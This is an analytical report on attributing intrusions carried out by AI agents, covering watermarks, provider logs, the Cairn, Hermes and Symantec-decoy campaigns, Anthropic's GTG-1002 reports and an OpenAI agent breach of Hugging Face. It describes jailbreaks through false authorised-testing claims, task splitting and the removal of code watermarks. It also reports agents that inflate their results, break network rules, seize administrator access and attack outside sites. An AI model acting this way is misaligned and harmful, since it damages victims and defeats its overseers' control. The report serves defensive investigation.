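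An intruder can also remove the watermark. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) found that deleting comments from the code sharply weakened two leading code watermarks, and proposes a design meant to withstand this. According to *RoCoMark* (2026), developers can't recover existing watermarks after another language model has rewritten the code. *SynMark* (2026) is designed to survive renamed variables and rearranged code but makes no claim about code that someone has generated afresh.

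*SynMark* can hide a short message in the code, not just a mark that is either present or absent. In principle the message could be a customer number. A 32-bit message could distinguish about four billion accounts, but longer messages need more code to carry them. Checking a mark normally requires the developer's cooperation because it depends on a secret key. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that would let the developer confirm a mark without revealing its signature. Watermarks don't help if the attacker runs an open model without the watermarking step.

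### Searching a provider's logs

A provider that still has its logs can search them for text the intruder left behind. If an intruder left a 15-line program with an unusual variable name and a misspelt comment, an identical program in one customer's session is much stronger evidence than any style classifier's score. Investigators don't need to identify the model before asking, since they can send the same text to every major provider. A style classifier would mostly help them decide which provider to ask first.

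A match between a recovered program and a provider's logs still needs checking. A responder who pastes the program into a chatbot puts the same text into the logs, so investigators should search for text that the model produced before the attack. Short or standard code may also appear in many innocent customers' sessions. A failed search shows little, because the provider may have deleted the session or never had it, or the harness may have changed the text before using it.

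The operator's own files can remove most of the doubt about which model was used. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which the attacker accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed online. Unit 42 used these files to identify the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent, without having to infer either from the victims' records.

### What a model's name establishes

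If investigators can reliably identify the model, they know who may hold the prompts, but the developer isn't always the right company to ask. Bisztray and colleagues obtained OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, and an attacker can do the same. OpenRouter would then have the customer's account, while OpenAI would see requests from OpenRouter. If the developer has published the model's weights, the attacker may have run the model without a provider.

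Style also can't show that the model carried out the intrusion, since a person can manually run a program that a chatbot wrote. Records of live behaviour, such as a decoy system's log of how an agent handled a masked password, are better evidence of whether the AI acted on its own.

Identifying the model does not show whether a human ordered the intrusion. A criminal who names a victim and a company whose test agent accidentally accesses someone else's server can use the same model, and their agents' code would have the same style.

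## What do accounts, servers and payments show about a human behind the attack?

Once investigators have identified the model, they know which company to ask for records, and they can use those records to look for a person behind the attack. An AI agent needs a computer, access to a model and a first instruction, and whoever supplies these usually leaves traces.

If an attacked company's log shows connections from a rented server, investigators may obtain the hosting company's customer record and a copy of the server's disk. The disk can contain the harness, the key it uses to reach a model provider, and the chat account through which the operator sends orders. The key leads to an account and its payment records. If the server also runs command and control, the channel through which an attacker sends instructions to compromised machines, its logs can connect the operator to other victims.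 The name on any of these records may belong to someone other than the attacker.

| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server, including command and control | Who rented the machine and which victims it contacted | The customer gave a false name, or the server belongs to an earlier victim |
| Model account or key | Whose model access the agent used | The key is stolen or belongs to a reseller |
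| Payment | A link to a bank customer or cryptocurrency wallet | The card is stolen, or the payer knows nothing of the attack |
| Chat account | That someone could send the agent orders, and when they did | The account has only an alias, or a program sent the messages |
| Recovered instruction | What the agent had to do, and often to whom | Another program or a stranger wrote it |

There seems to be no public count of how often the account behind an attack was stolen, but attempts to steal model access are common. An intruder stole credentials from a decoy AI server run by the security company Sekoia and tried to misuse the server's agent. A decoy run by Symantec, another security company, logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Attempts to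 use stolen keys were among the most common kinds of request.

Accounts at other services can be more informative. In a campaign against users of the print-management software PaperCut, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, found that the attacker had built target lists through a commercial scanning service, using a key that investigators identified. The service's records of searches made with that key would be direct evidence of how the attacker chose victims, which a model provider's bill is not.

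Anthropic could examine accounts on its own service when it investigated a 2025 espionage case. A credential match helped connect the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI. Most investigators have neither advantage, and those in three 2026 cases depended on attackers' mistakes.

### Fagerland's open panels

In September 2026, the security company Gambit Security recovered a server that a criminal had used to prepare attacks. It held several AI harnesses, including an open-source one called Cairn. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, knew that people often leave the control pages of such tools open to anyone on the web. After Gambit's discovery, he looked for Cairn's control pages with search engines for internet-connected machines and found more than 20 that were probably in malicious use (Fagerland, 2026, *Inside Cairn*).

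A Cairn project consists of a starting point and a goal. The agents post their discoveries and planned next steps on a shared board, where a human operator can add hints. An investigator who finds an open panel can therefore read the original instruction and check there for later human help.

One Chinese-speaking actor, probably a person or a small group, had 14 of the panels and more than 1,100 projects. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report, describes instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters that sketched the preferred tactics. The campaign began on 25 September, and by mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and breached over 100. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the model use cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful intrusion.

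*Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports that attacks, successful or not, lasted just under 23 hours on average, and counts 1,139 projects for this actor. If both figures are right, about 50 projects were running at any moment over the three weeks. One person could not have directed that many step by step, so the case for high execution autonomy is good.

It is harder to say who chose the victims. A typical task, translated by Fagerland, describes its targets as real shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million. Automated browser software had already checked that each site accepted orders. Fagerland thinks the actor largely automated the feeding of tasks to the agents, so quite possibly nobody read the name of the farm equipment maker Deere, one of the companies Reuters identified as victims. A person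 still seems to have decided what kind of company to attack, and so to have approved any target that fitted the description. Judging by the tasks, a human directed the attack and AI carried it out.

The number of breaches is less certain than the number of attempts. Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and two smaller businesses confirmed incidents, but most of the other companies in the Cairn data did not reply to Reuters. The rest of the count relies heavily on the agents' own records of their work, which can be wrong. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, an analysis of a different campaign, found that worker agents kept receiving assignments based on an unsupported claim of success, even though more than 27 follow-up tests had failed.

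There was little payment evidence. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the $5,000 is an estimate, not a bill, and that it is very difficult to determine which models the attacker used. According to the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a software component in the panels was named "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash". Fagerland takes this to mean Anthropic's Claude Code harness with a cheap DeepSeek model. If so, the prompts went to DeepSeek or a reseller of its model, and Anthropic may have no record of them despite the name. A bill of about $240 a day would also look ordinary among a provider's business customers.

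An investigator also can't assume that a panel's owner wrote everything on it. The open pages displayed controls for adding data and redirecting agents to other targets, although NorForge did not test whether a stranger could use them. Because 14 panels had similar tasks, a stranger is unlikely to be the source of the whole campaign, but an investigator would need to check a single target that didn't fit the pattern. The panels also contained keys and passwords, 11% of which a scanning tool confirmed as valid, so other hackers could have used the access that one had stolen.

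Fagerland grouped the panels by language, targets and hosting company. These groupings are good evidence of a human principal, the person on whose behalf the agents worked, but they don't identify that person. TechRadar's headline calls the Chinese-speaking hacker Chinese, but the language of the instructions can't establish that.

### The Hermes operator

The operator whose exposed files let Unit 42 identify DeepSeek and the Hermes Agent harness left clearer evidence. This person sent the agent orders through Telegram, a messaging app. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the operator's home folder instead of an isolated one, which exposed the operator's keys, target lists and command history, as well as the agent's session logs, on the open internet.

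In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent looked for servers running a program with a known flaw. It found 84 installations, but its attempts failed because of how the owners had configured the software. It then compared ten product families and chose n8n, a workflow automation program with 25,209 exposed installations in China. The agent sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but those required a login. The recovered session ends after it tried more than 50 others without success.

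Unit 42 was "unable to recover additional operator input beyond the initial task", but the operator may have sent messages that are missing from the saved files. Still, according to the log, the agent dropped a failed approach, picked a new product and selected its own servers, and it explained each change in its written reasoning. Unit 42 overstates the achievement when it equates minutes of this work with hundreds of hours of manual analysis, since a person could check 40 servers in an afternoon.

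The confirmed damage came from the operator's manual campaigns, which used conventional scripts. The operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. The operator also attacked a government body in Malaysia for several days and returned to it with measures to hide the source of the connections. Unit 42 considers this a sign of stronger intent than the agent's indiscriminate search through Chinese systems.

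An investigator with only the agent's log would have described an autonomous attacker that compromised nobody. One with only the victims' logs would have inferred a competent human attacker and might have found no sign of AI. The exposed folder connected the two sets of logs, showing that execution autonomy has to be judged separately for each part of an operation. The operator is also fairly clearly responsible for the automated part. The agent chose servers because the operator had set its initial task and written a procedure for it to search the internet for machines.

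Unit 42 traced the operator through two aliases, knaithe and KnYuan, and an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the operator maintained a tool that collects news of software flaws. From this activity, Unit 42 places the operator in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. The operator connected to DeepSeek directly but sent requests to Western models through a third-party proxy service. Despite the proxy, before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had flagged and disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign. OpenAI worked from refused requests and Unit 42 from the operator's files, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either finding alone.

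Other operators have exposed themselves in the same way. Panwar, a consultant at the security company CloudSEK, found one who ran a fleet of AI coding agents and had published a whole home folder, including stolen data. The investigation in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) also began with an open folder on an attacker's server. These cases make tracing an attack to a person look easier than it is, because careful operators seldom appear in such reports. Fagerland saw no sign of state-sponsored hackers on the open Cairn panels and supposed that such hackers would know how to secure their panels. Weeks later, Unit 42 described a Cairn campaign that it assessed, with moderate confidence, to be intelligence collection linked to China.

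### Running on other people's models

Symantec set up a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack tool sent it their entire working prompt, expecting a live model to carry it out. According to Help Net Security, they directed the model to scan for targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines. The prompt also contained a "Skynet" mode, in which the agent was to keep finding and infecting machines without asking permission. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports a limit of 100,000 actions without human approval and about 74 tools.

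The decoy ran none of these tools, so the capture is excellent evidence of what the operators wanted but doesn't show what the agent achieved, how many victims there were, or whether any model ever got near 100,000 steps. A day later, a request came from a different address for the model to decode a hidden command, which turned out to be a script for installing mining software.

When operators run an agent on someone else's model, the payments don't lead back to them, because the bill goes to the model's owner. If they use a stolen key for a commercial service, police who follow the payments find another victim. The operators also avoid having their own account banned.

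Attackers who hijack a company's AI server have to send their prompts to the model on it, which is how Symantec obtained the prompts. The company may therefore hold the instructions for attacks on other organisations. If it wipes the server to remove the intruders, it may destroy the best evidence for investigating those attacks.

Mined coins have to go to a payout address, which can also be a clue to who was behind the attack. The script or the settings it downloads would normally contain this address. But the tool mined Monero, a currency designed to conceal who pays whom, so the address may not help identify anyone.

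### Who wrote the instruction?

A recovered instruction is the best single piece of evidence that a human directed the attack because, unlike server, account and payment records, it contains a goal. Those records show who supplied the means, which may have nothing to do with the choice of victim. OpenAI supplied the models and computers for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a complete set of bills would have led to OpenAI, even though it had not picked the target.

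*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers the Cairn campaign, which Unit 42 described in November. It reports 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, often started with little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Even these short instructions identified the target. One task also included gateway addresses, group names and shared passwords for several of the target's sites. Someone must have gathered these beforehand, either by hand or with an earlier agent.

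The attackers added a preamble in Chinese to the same instructions, falsely saying that every job was authorised security testing, and each operation generated a file that falsely described the work as client-approved. These claims were meant to make the models cooperate. An investigator who believed them would have closed the case as a legitimate test. Fagerland did find apparently genuine security tests on open panels, and an investigator can check such a claim by asking the supposed client.

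It can also be hard to tell who wrote an instruction. In a system with many agents, one agent writes instructions for others, so an order to attack a particular server may have come from software. Investigators need to find the earliest instruction in the chain and how it got there. If it came from a chat account that a person also used for other conversations, that is strong evidence that a human wrote it. If it was a task that an automated feed added to a panel, investigators need to find out who built the feed and what they told it to collect.

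Finding no instruction is much less informative than finding one, because the operator may have deleted the instruction or given it another way, or the files may be incomplete, as Unit 42's were.

### When there is no payment trail

Even if nobody seems to have paid for the model, a human may have been behind the attack. In the Symantec case, the operators wrote detailed orders but paid for none of the model use. An operator may also run a model at home or use a reseller that keeps poor records. Sometimes the records exist but a foreign company won't hand them over.

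A missing payment trail proves little about whether a person directed an attack. As a made-up example, suppose AI agents carry out 1,000 intrusions, people directed 980 of them, and 40% of those 980 left no payment trail because the attackers used stolen or self-run models. That is 392 intrusions. Even if all 20 undirected intrusions also left no trail, people would have directed 392 of the 412 intrusions without one, or 95%.

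The assumption about the 20 is generous, because undirected attacks can have an obvious payer. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers had traced unauthorised actions on these sites to agents seemingly built by OpenAI. If they are right, OpenAI was paying for agents whose actions it had not authorised. In such a case, a payment trail identifies the company that has to stop the agents, but doesn't show whether anyone wanted the result.

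The absence of a payment trail to a person would be stronger evidence of autonomous operation if an agent could support itself financially. Such an agent would need income, perhaps from theft or cryptocurrency mining, and a wallet that its software controlled. Payments from the wallet would go to hosting companies and model providers, and would rise and fall with the agent's earnings. No money would reach an account in a person's name. Investigators would still need to explain how the agent got its first server, because it would have had to run somewhere before it earned anything. An agent that relied entirely on stolen models and hijacked machines might make no payments, and its only financial trace would be cryptocurrency accumulating at an address.

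A patient criminal's wallet could look the same for months. Better evidence would be an agent that kept renewing its servers after police had arrested its operator and seized every device with access to the wallet. Even that would show only that nobody was still running the agent, and someone could have chosen its victims earlier.

None of the investigators in these cases reports a confirmed self-funding agent. The tool Symantec describes comes closest, because each compromise could fund the next (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*). That is how the tool was designed, and the decoy could not show whether the scheme had ever paid for itself. "Rogue" is also the wrong word for the agent, since its operators had ordered it to scan, infect and mine without permission.

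## How strong was the evidence in Anthropic's 2025 reports?

In 2025 Anthropic caught two attackers who were using its own Claude models, so it could read their prompts without needing to find an exposed server. It labelled the first campaign GTG-2002 and the second GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its term for people who misuse AI. Anthropic published very little of what it had read, and the dispute over the second campaign was largely about how far to trust its account.

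### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data unless the victims paid, usually asking for between $75,000 and $500,000. Claude Code searched networks, collected passwords, sorted the stolen files, suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes.

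The operator kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code consults for every request. They included a false story about authorised security testing, the operator's preferred methods, and rules for ranking victims. Instructions like these are direct evidence of what a person wanted. But Anthropic published only simulated versions, with bracketed descriptions replacing most of the details, so readers can see the kind of instructions the operator wrote but must trust Anthropic for the rest.

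Anthropic's description of who was in charge of the operation it reported in August changed within three months. It first wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", and Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) compared that operation with the espionage campaign and described the humans in the earlier case as "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions can be true if Klein meant that Claude carried out the steps and the later report meant that humans set the goals. Anthropic still seems to have stressed the model's role when the case was new and the humans' role when it had a more striking case to report.

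The extortion campaign may even have required human approval at fewer points than the espionage campaign. In one of the simulated documents, the operator had disabled Claude Code's requests for confirmation, whereas the spies had Claude stop for approval at set points.

It is reasonable to call the extortion campaign human-directed because the criminal set the goal and wrote the rules for choosing victims. The criminal probably didn't know most of the victims' names in advance, since Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones. The operator of the Cairn panels similarly approved any shopping site that met a description.

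### The espionage campaign, phase by phase

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it. The attackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* gives the number as four. The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code that passed small tasks to several instances of Claude and tracked the results.

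| Phase | What Claude did | What the humans did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Entered the targets and posed as employees of security firms |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel | Set the task |
| 3. Finding a way in | Found a weakness, wrote and tested code to exploit it, and used it (1 to 4 hours in the example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
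| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tested what they opened | Authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours in the example) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
| 6. Documentation | Wrote records of the whole attack | Apparently handed the access to other teams |

In a shorter post with the same title as the full report, Anthropic estimated that people made "perhaps 4-6" critical decisions per campaign. The report mentions four kinds: people chose the target, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, approved using stolen passwords to get further into the network, and decided which data to take and keep.

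The last of these decisions may have come too late to count as an approval. In the example for phase 5, Claude created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results "to local system", sorted them and wrote a summary. A person approved what to take only after that. If the "local system" belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later account by three Anthropic employees, describes a human directing the final download to the attackers' machine. The two accounts agree only if Claude had first copied the data to some machine in between.

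Claude did not have to wait for a human before creating the hidden account, which was a consequential step. The share of consequential decisions that had to wait for a human was therefore below 100%. Nobody can calculate the exact share, because Anthropic gives the number of human decisions but not the number Claude made between them.

### What the 80 to 90% is a percentage of

The best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90% of it, but Anthropic's wording varies. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that Claude executed 80 to 90% of "tactical" work, while humans contributed an estimated 10 to 20% of "total effort". In the post, it wrote that AI performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign". The post makes the larger claim, because tactical work excludes choosing targets and other strategic decisions, which Anthropic assigns to humans. The larger claim is the one that spread, and VentureBeat,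 for example, wrote that the hackers had automated 90% of an espionage campaign.

Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, but it gives no rule for counting. Its own examples don't produce the figure. If Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review, Claude's share of the time was between 86% and 99%. The database example gives the same range. Counting requests instead of time would put Claude's share above 99.8%, with five human approvals among 3,000 requests.

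The published figure of 80 to 90% is lower than either count, which suggests that Anthropic allowed for human work the examples leave out, such as building the framework and checking Claude's results. That would be sensible, but it would also make the figure a rough judgement of effort that nobody outside the company can reproduce.

Anthropic also could not see all of the human work because, as it acknowledges, it can see only the use of Claude. Claude's logs would not include any work the attackers did elsewhere, such as renting servers, studying targets, consulting another model or debating what to steal, or the work of the teams that apparently took over the access afterwards, unless those teams used Claude too. The human share of the whole espionage operation, from choosing a victim to reading the stolen data, could therefore be well above 20%.

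The framework also makes the 80 to 90% figure harder to interpret. According to the report, the framework's "orchestration logic" tracked the attack, managed the move from one phase to the next and combined the results. This is conventional software, and whoever wrote it decided the order of the phases in advance. If Anthropic credited this work to the AI, part of the 80 to 90% is scripted automation of a kind that existed long before language models.

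It is also unclear who divided the attacks into small tasks. According to the full report, Claude acted as an orchestrator that broke a complex attack into pieces for other instances of Claude. According to the Anthropic post, the attackers broke the attacks down themselves so that each piece looked innocent, and Klein told VentureBeat the same. Both may have happened at different levels. Planning the sequence of an attack is skilled work, so whether a person or the model did it affects the estimate.

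### Sorting the evidence

Anthropic presents several kinds of evidence together as proof of an unprecedented level of autonomy. Some of it concerns how independently the AI carried out tasks, and some concerns where the goals came from.

| Evidence | Execution autonomy | Origin of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Operators entered the targets | None | Strong, if the account is accurate |
| Operators falsely claimed to be security testers | None | Suggests that a person knew the work was unauthorised |
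| Pauses for human approval | Show where people stepped in | Show that people wanted the attack to continue |
| Several requests a second | Rules out a person typing each prompt | None |
| Far more text going into Claude than coming out | Weak | None |
| Invented and exaggerated results | Show that Claude reported on its own work, and that people had to check it | None |

Anthropic writes that the tempo "proves" the use of an autonomous model. It can judge this better than a victim could, because it was counting requests to a language model, and an ordinary scanner makes none. The rate rules out someone chatting with Claude and copying out its advice. But a simple script that sends Claude one stolen file after another to summarize can also make several requests a second, without Claude deciding anything about the attack. As at Hugging Face, the speed may also have come from running many agents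 at once. Thirty agents that each call the model once every ten seconds make three requests a second.

The imbalance between input and output is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests when it takes this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen data and not writing explanations for people. The software that runs an agent sends the whole conversation so far with every request. If a conversation starts at 1,000 words and grows by 1,000 at each step, 100 of them written by the model, then after 100 steps the model has read about five million words and written 10,000. A programmer using an agent to fix a website would produce the same disparity. The argument works only if Anthropic counted each piece of text once, and it doesn't say whether it did.

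Claude's mistakes are more useful as evidence. It "frequently overstated findings", claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. A company that wanted only to impress people with its model would have had reason to leave this out, so the account is somewhat more believable. The mistakes also cast doubt on the stated review times. Anthropic says the attackers had to carefully validate every claimed result, but ten minutes was not long to check up to four hours of work. Either they checked less carefully, or they did some of the checking outside the review time in the example.

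The company used Claude extensively to analyse the data in its own investigation. It doesn't say how it guarded against the same errors there.

The evidence about intent is simpler and probably better, because Anthropic could read the prompts. Claude received its tasks without the wider malicious context, so it was in no position to choose the campaign's purpose. Genuine testers also say they are doing security testing, so the false claim proves little by itself, but Anthropic notified affected organisations, and one that had commissioned a test would presumably have said so. However, Anthropic did not publish any prompt that named a target, even with the name removed.

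### Corrections and the attribution to China

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the post's claim that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original rate was roughly a thousand times too high, and request speed was the evidence Anthropic relied on most for execution autonomy. The full report gives the lower rate but also calls the request rates "physically impossible", which is true only for a person typing.

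The correction note lists one other change, an added link to the full report, and none to the attribution. In the post, Anthropic assesses "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, while in the full report it states this as fact. By September 2026, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic was calling the campaign a "suspected" state-sponsored one. The company never published the evidence behind any of these versions. The Debrief's *Anthropic's first autonomous AI hack claim exposes the new front* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who called the claim an accusation "made without evidence".

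The attribution could be wrong without affecting the finding that humans directed the campaign. It concerns which humans they were.

### The critics and the replies

Security specialists first objected that the report lacked indicators of compromise (IOCs), the server addresses, file hashes and similar traces that would help others recognise the same attack. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant's complaint that Anthropic had not given defenders "a single IOC". Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and expected no practical effect on defenders, since existing detection would probably catch the open-source tools the attackers had used. Beaumont had also found the August report odd.

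The complaint is fair, because the attackers ran servers for remote commands, and Claude's records probably contained some of the servers' addresses. Another organisation could have searched its logs for those addresses and perhaps confirmed that it had been a target. The Debrief defends the omissions on the grounds that detailed logs and victims' identities might help copycats and complicate police work. That would justify withholding names and attack code, but not a count of requests by hour or the times at which humans intervened.

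Publishing indicators of compromise would not have settled the argument about autonomy, because that depends on the prompts, which no outside body is known to have checked. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but does not say whether any of them examined the 80 to 90% estimate.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the 90% figure. In remarks to Ars Technica quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he refused to believe that attackers could get more out of the models than other people can, and asked why the models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time". He seems to have taken the figure for a success rate, but Anthropic was estimating Claude's share of the work, and Claude could do 90% of the work and do much of it badly. The handful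 of intrusions from about 30 targets and the invented passwords point to an unreliable tool that the attackers ran many times, which is close to the experience Tentler described.

The more substantial objection is about how new the attack was. Researchers in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* said that agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human input, and did not automate attacks much better than decades-old hacking tools. The first point conflicts less with Anthropic's account than it seems to, because in that account a person approved each major step. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* lists Anthropic among those saying that effective AI-driven attacks still need skilled people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-powered Anthropic hack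 is just the beginning* treats the case as the start of a new era but acknowledges that the attack was not entirely autonomous.

On the second point, Anthropic had already agreed that the attackers used ordinary tools and put their own development work into connecting them. It replied more fully seven months later, when Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with other accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity, 832 in all. GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued attack techniques, against a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk attackers used a similar number. They argue that GTG-1002 stood out because its AI chained the techniques together and adapted when it met systems that nobody had prepared it for, such as an unfamiliar process for signing software.

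Adaptation of that kind is the right sort of evidence, and the account of it is more specific than anything in the November report. But the account also comes from Anthropic, and one of its three writers, Klein, heads the team that investigated the campaign. They also gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but the score isn't independent evidence. The scoring method is Anthropic's own, Claude does part of the grading, and using a coding agent raises the score.

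Other critics questioned the company's motives, including the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, thought defenders should prepare whatever the details of the campaign turned out to be. He wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that it would be foolish to assume AI hacking will stay as weak as the sceptics think it is.

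### MITRE's entry

MITRE's public catalogue of attacks describes the campaign as people using a tool, whereas Anthropic wrote that Claude discovered and exploited weaknesses autonomously. The MITRE entry begins with human operators who "used Claude Code agents" and other tools to automate their work. In almost every line that follows, "the adversary used Claude Code to" scan, collect or copy something. MITRE also lists access to Claude Code among the capabilities the attackers obtained, next to network scanners and password crackers.

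MITRE's wording correctly attributes the intent to people, because they chose the targets. But it is a poor guide to how autonomously the AI carried out the attack, since someone can "use" a program that runs unattended for six hours, and MITRE notes in places that the agents needed little human involvement. The wording probably reflects the catalogue's format more than a judgement about this case, because the catalogue describes what adversaries do and each entry needs an adversary as its subject. Guru and colleagues complain that the catalogue has no category for an AI that directs a whole attack, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

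MITRE's entry follows Anthropic's published account closely, even in the kinds of system Claude examined, so it doesn't corroborate that account. It is more cautious than the 2025 reports in one respect, calling the group a "likely China nexus" actor.

### How the later reports describe autonomy

Anthropic's June 2026 analysis suggests that GTG-1002 was exceptional at the time. Of the 832 banned accounts it covers, which date from March 2025 to March 2026, only 54 had used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network. Most used it to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malicious programs. The sample contains only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the true proportion may differ. Guru and colleagues sum up GTG-1002 as "Human intent, AI execution", which separates intent from execution more clearly than the earlier description of it as "the first reported AI-orchestrated"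 campaign.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that attackers of every class it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. It now treats autonomy as a range. At one end, people ask Claude for help writing malware. Further along, Claude runs commands inside a victim's network while a person makes each decision about targets, as in a Russian espionage operation Anthropic calls GTG-20006. At the other end, groups of agents attack several victims at once for hours or days with hardly any supervision.

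Anthropic cautions that humans have kept the decisions that matter most to them, including the choice of targets, and that autonomy and harm "are separate axes". In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step, a detail that summaries can easily omit. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that humans were often overseers rather than hands-on operators.

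The first caveat is a poor fit for the case of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that ran a reconnaissance program. The program started from industries the operators had selected and used the findings of each round to add targets for the next, so software chose at least some of the individual organisations. This hardly matters if the group only wanted to scan them. If an agent had gone on to break into one of the added organisations, an investigator would have to decide whether the operators' original selection covered it.

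The September report also gives outsiders more to check than either of the 2025 reports did. For several groups it lists indicators of compromise, such as server addresses, domain names and malware names. Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006 matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, and that Microsoft had described the group's method of attacking guests through hotel WiFi in July. Other companies can use this material to confirm that the intrusions took place and, in some cases, who was behind them. But the evidence for how much of the work Claude did, and which decisions people kept, is still in prompts that only Anthropic and the attackers have read.

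## How was the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion traced to OpenAI's agents?

Hugging Face did not have the agents' prompts, whereas Anthropic could read its attackers' prompts from the start. OpenAI had the prompts but did not know that its agents had attacked anyone outside the company. After Hugging Face's first announcement, Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days to find out that they were investigating the same intrusion.

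### What Hugging Face inferred

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and service credentials, and that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The company did not know which model was involved and had reported the incident to law enforcement.

The company pointed to many thousands of actions, the many short-lived computing environments that carried them out, and command and control that moved itself between public services. Each of these could also be the work of humans, since criminals rent many machines and automate their communications too. The intruder's software also looked like a harness for security research, and the agents did turn out to be taking a security test.

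An attack log of more than 17,000 events gave better support for the inference. It was probably the log that Hugging Face had retrieved from the agents' outside base, since the company's later reconstruction contained a similar number of actions (17,600). If so, Hugging Face had evidence from outside its own systems. The base was a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal ran there, and the agents had broken into it. An investigator who asked Modal for the customer's name would therefore have found another victim.

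Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an openly published model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days.

Later evidence confirmed the finding about execution, but Hugging Face guessed wrong about the model. It supposed that the attacker had either tricked a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards or used an unrestricted open one. In either case, someone would have chosen the model for a hostile purpose. Hugging Face did not mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own model with the safeguards switched off.

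The intruder's methods would not have corrected the mistake. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the attack's speed and autonomy were new, but its techniques were not. Familiar techniques could not show Hugging Face whether a criminal, a government or nobody had ordered the attack.

### What OpenAI had already seen

By then, OpenAI had been receiving warnings about its agents for seven weeks. Some of the later ones came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI's August technical report lists the warnings, and Constantin's article describes the response to the first.

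| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using a shared server as a message board, and agents were reaching the internet against the rules | Let the run continue |
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network, which responders linked to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared server failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

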